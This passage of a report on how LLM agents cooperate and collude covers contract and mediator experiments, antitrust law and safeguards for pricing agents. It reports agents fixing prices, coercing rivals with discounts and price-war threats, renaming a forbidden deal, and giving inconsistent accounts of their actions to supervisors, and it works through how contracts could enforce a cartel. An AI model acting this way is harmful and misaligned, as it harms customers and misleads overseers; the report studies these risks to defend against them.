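| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without any arrangement, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts did best on average, but most of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did better than both, so the ranking depends partly on the situation.

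### Why contracts and mediators did best

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these arrangements can support full cooperation among players who calculate correctly, if repeated dealings are likely enough to continue. The gaps in the table therefore come from how the models behaved.

A good contract requires the least of agents, because once everyone has signed, each agent's best move is to cooperate, and it doesn't have to predict what the others will do. In a repeated game, an agent has to judge whether its partner will return a favor. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before anyone had given them a reason to.

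A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma can cooperate for both players if both let it move for them, and defect for a player who uses it alone. If the partner uses the mediator, a player earns 2 by using it too, compared with 1 by defecting independently. If the partner defects independently, the mediator also defects, so the player earns 1 instead of the 0 they would get by cooperating. Using this mediator is never worse than moving independently, but GPT-4o and Qwen still failed to use mediators consistently. The researchers think this is why contracts did better.

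The group needed only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

Reputation was surprisingly bad at encouraging cooperation. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, and giving them more history made the results worse. A marketplace that shows agents one another's full trading records may therefore get less cooperation than its designers expect. A simple label such as "reliable" might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

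The same study included a simulated market in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Without any arrangement, the captured gain fell from 7% to 2%, because the more cooperative models lost users. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 99%. Companies that choose agents by their profits could therefore raise or lower the captured gain, depending on the rules the agents trade under.

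Contracts can also hurt a player that signs a bad one. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between repeats, so its true average could be much higher or lower.

### A contract worked through

Under a sample contract in the paper, a player who cooperates receives 5 points from the other player, and a player who defects gives the other player 8 points. The table applies this contract to the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell lists the first player's points, then the second player's.

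| Moves | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the first player defects | 3, 0 | −10, 13 |
| Only the second player defects | 0, 3 | 13, −10 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without the contract, a player earns one point more by defecting than by cooperating, and with it 12 points less, whatever its partner does. The transfer from a defector to its partner is much larger than it needs to be, since anything over one point would make defecting worse than cooperating.

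If both players cooperate, their payments cancel out, so the contract costs them nothing, like a threat that succeeds. But unlike a threat, the contract doesn't rely on the players to do what they promised, because the experimenters' software made the payments automatically.

The contract is not a bribe in this report's sense, because both players accept it openly, the rules allow it and no outsider loses by it. The payoff calculation would be the same if an outsider did. Agents also need to recognize bad contracts. The same sample ballot includes one that takes 6 points from a player for cooperating and gives it 11 for defecting, which makes the original problem much worse.

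An older experiment suggests that simple contracts are safer. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 agents propose penalties for breaking an agreement. In one example, a player earns $20 by complying with the contract and $30 by breaking it, so any penalty above $10 makes complying more profitable. A $15 penalty, for instance, leaves the offender with $15.

Contracts tripled the total reward in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it by only 33% in a more complicated game, where agents picked apples that grew back more slowly if they picked too many. When Yan and colleagues also let agents choose whom to contract with and for how long, they did worse. Newer models may cope better with complicated terms, but a company can avoid the risk by using few terms.

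### When the contract is only a sentence in the instructions

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar arrangements without enforcing any of them. Its stories describe high-stakes decisions structured as simple two-player games. In one, a defense minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model played against a copy of itself. The researchers then added a few sentences to each story describing a contract, penalty, payment, message or mediator, and measured how often the two copies chose the pair of moves with the highest total payoff.

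In the current version of the paper, which covers 1,535 stories and six models, the additions raised this rate from 62% by between 3 percentage points (for contracts) and 31 points (for a mediator). These results replace those in the first version, which covered 2,009 stories and reported gains of 14 to 18 points.

Unlike the mediator in *CoopEval*, this one could not move on a player's behalf. It only recommended an action, which the text described as balancing the organization's interests with "systemic stability". In a prisoner's dilemma, a player that ignored the advice would still earn more, so the gain of 31 points shows that the models followed advice from a respected source. Agents this willing to follow advice might also follow a trade association that recommends a minimum price, although the study did not test this.

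The contract text was also flawed because it told each player that the other side had signed a binding agreement, but not that the player itself was bound. This helps to explain the results in Chicken, where a player that is sure the other will swerve does best by going straight. Both copies received this assurance, and the collision rate rose from 6% to 38%. A non-binding message that the other player would swerve raised it to 26%. An agent under a real contract should be told clearly what its own obligations are, as well as its partner's.

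The models also responded very differently. Averaged over the additions, DeepSeek V3.2 improved by 31 points and GPT-5 Mini by only 4.

Cooperation also depended on how the researchers described the game. Without any additions, both copies cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemma stories. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium about 91% of the time. This fits the near-universal defection in *CoopEval*, which also used bare payoffs. A pricing agent that is given mostly figures may therefore be less cooperative than tests based on stories suggest.

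### How the same tools can support a cartel

*CoopEval* presents the traveler's dilemma as a price war between two sellers. They cooperate by both charging $5 instead of competing down to $2, and the game doesn't include the customers who would pay the difference. Contracts, which captured 71% of the gain from cooperation in this game, functioned as price-fixing agreements. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could help agents collude at society's expense.

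A contract would work just as well on the drinks street. A seller that undercuts the $2.15 floor makes $38.40 that day instead of $13. Suppose all three sellers sign a contract under which anyone charging less than $2.15 pays $26, split between the other two. If one seller undercuts while the others comply, it keeps $12.40, less than the $13 it would have earned by complying. The other two receive $13 each, which covers what they lost. The sellers would then keep the floor even if the market closed for good the next day, whereas without a contract they would need a discount factor of at least 0.66.

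A mediator could do the same. Suppose the sellers can let shared software set their prices, and it charges $2.15 if all three use it and $1.50 if any seller sets its own price. A seller that leaves to undercut the others immediately competes against a price of $1.50 and earns nothing.

Courts will not enforce a contract to fix prices, but software that holds deposits and pays them out automatically could. The operator of a marketplace for agents would therefore need to check what a contract governs before executing it. Payments that depend on whether a seller delivers on time protect the buyer, while those that depend on a rival's prices usually harm the rival's customers.

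Contracts among some agents can also provoke the others. In the apple game, Yan and colleagues let half of the agents make contracts. These agents did better at first, but the others began picking apples more aggressively, and their advantage shrank.

### Supervising agents that set prices

A company can also supervise an agent's prices directly. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared logging an agent's decisions, asking it once to revise its price, and vetoing the price. The most effective method varied by model, and one of the three models kept its prices above the competitive level under every method. The agents' private notes, public explanations and answers to a disclosure question also gave different impressions of what they were doing, and none was reliable on its own.

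A company that changes its model should therefore test its supervision again. Vetoes are also easier to use in an experiment than in a real market, because the experimenters know the competitive price. A supervisor in a real company usually doesn't know rivals' costs, and could block a reasonable price or approve a collusive one.

### Price agreements and control of resale prices

An agreement between competing sellers to charge at least $2.15 is illegal in itself under section 1 of the Sherman Act, so the sellers cannot defend it by arguing that the price was reasonable. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits price-fixing, and the authorities do not have to prove that prices rose. The US Federal Trade Commission treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition, even if the invitation is rejected.

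American federal law is more lenient when a supplier controls its customers' resale prices. In *Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007), the Supreme Court held that courts must weigh the benefits and harms of a minimum resale price. One possible benefit is that shops that cannot undercut one another may spend more on advice and service. Some states are stricter, including Maryland, which prohibits minimum resale prices by statute. Under *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a supplier may also announce its terms and refuse to supply anyone who ignores them. But if it seeks and receives a promise to comply, a court may find an agreement.

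The European Union treats minimum resale prices as a serious restriction. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines on supply agreements list indirect ways of imposing them, including discounts that depend on keeping to a price level, threats, and delayed or suspended deliveries. Opus 5 used two of these in the July arena by offering rivals price-linked discounts and threatening a price war.

A wholesaler that also sells to the public competes with the shops it supplies. The table shows how the law applies to such a wholesaler.

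| What the wholesaler does | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with rival retailers that all will charge at least $2.15 | Illegal in itself | Prohibited |
| Gives a discount only to rivals that charge at least $2.15, with no wider agreement | Courts generally weigh benefits and harms | A serious restriction, rarely allowed |
| Uses this discount to enforce a floor that the retailers have agreed | Probably part of an illegal price agreement | Prohibited |
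| Suggests a retail price without pressure or reward | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |

The second row is the least certain in the United States, because a rival could argue that the wholesaler is acting as a competitor. The supplier in *Leegin* also owned some shops, but a federal appeals court still treated its pricing policy as a supplier's and weighed the policy's effects in 2010, after the case returned to the lower courts.

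This leniency would hardly help a company run by people that behaved like Opus 5. Opus 5 agreed on minimum prices directly with competitors, and a prosecutor could argue that the discounts served to enforce those agreements.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers coercion only in connection with a "common pricing algorithm". The law defines this as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm to carry out an illegal agreement. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing others to adopt its recommended price.

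The shared pricing software on the drinks street would probably fall under this definition. An email in which one seller's agent demands a price of $2.15 probably would not, unless the price came from an algorithm that several sellers used. It is less clear whether the definition would cover competing sellers that each used a separate agent based on the same model. Other parts of California's antitrust law and federal law could still apply to the email.

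### Who is responsible for an agent's agreement

A company cannot avoid responsibility just because software set its prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors treat a company as liable for what its pricing algorithm does, just as it would be for an employee or consultant working under its control. In the United States, David Topkins, who sold posters through Amazon's marketplace, agreed in 2015 to plead guilty to fixing prices with rivals. They had used pricing software to carry out their agreement. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company sued for harm from arguing in its defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

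Topkins had made the agreement himself and used software only to carry it out, but two language-model agents could agree on a price without any person knowing. The Commission's comparison with an employee suggests that a company would still be liable under EU law for its agent's agreement. Liability is less certain under the Sherman Act, because American courts look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme and might have to decide whether an agent's commitment counts as its owner's.

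Merely receiving a proposal can also create a legal problem. In the *Eturas* case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message saying that it would cap their online discounts. In 2016, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part, unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting clearly or reporting it. An agent that reads a rival's proposal and tells no one could leave its owner in a similar position.

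High prices that arise without any agreement are much harder to challenge. In the United States and the EU, companies may generally observe their rivals' prices and respond independently. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment reached high prices without exchanging messages. If real sellers' agents did the same, customers could pay cartel prices even though no one had clearly broken the law.

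### What companies that deploy agents can do

Most practical safeguards have had only partial tests, and few of those involved agents trading against each other over many months.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Forbid price agreements and coercion in the agent's instructions | Partly tested. Pricing agents in one study responded to a simple instruction not to collude. Ethical warnings worked on most larger models in another study, but less well on small ones. |
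| Give agents simple, enforceable contracts for lawful cooperation | Tested in short games, where contracts did best on average |
| Require a person to approve unusual agreements or payments | Untested in these experiments |
| Keep records of messages and prices | Partly tested. Anto and Vazquez found that the effect of logging and other supervision depended on the model. |
| Explain penalties to the agent | Partly tested. In Cahyono's experiment, naming the violation greatly reduced collusion in one model and slightly in two others. |
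| Provide an authority that investigates complaints | Untested among competing sellers |

A goal such as "maximise the bank balance" leaves an agent to work out the limits for itself. The instructions could allow it to quote genuine offers from other suppliers and refuse customers who do not pay, but forbid it to discuss retail prices with competitors or make supply depend on those prices. Specific examples matter because an agent may reconsider a forbidden agreement under a milder name, as Fable 5 did.

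Limits on what an agent can sign and spend hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. A company could therefore let its agent buy stock up to a fixed amount, while its payment system holds any transfer to a competitor until a person approves it. This would stop most bribes, but not threats or price cuts.

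A useful record would include the agent's prices, costs and supply terms as well as its emails. If a competitor proposes a price floor, the agent should refuse in writing and alert a person. In light of *Eturas*, doing so would also help the company show that it did not take part. Blocking messages between agents is not a substitute, because Anthropic's agents matched prices even without a private channel.

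Finally, agents need a third party to take disputes to. A marketplace operator could answer complaints, compare price histories to see who acted first and penalise false accusations. It would have to act quickly, since delay makes cheating more attractive. It would also have to consider whether the broken agreement deserved protection. For example, when Sol complained about Opus 5's price cut, the right response would have been to investigate the price floor that Sol had proposed.
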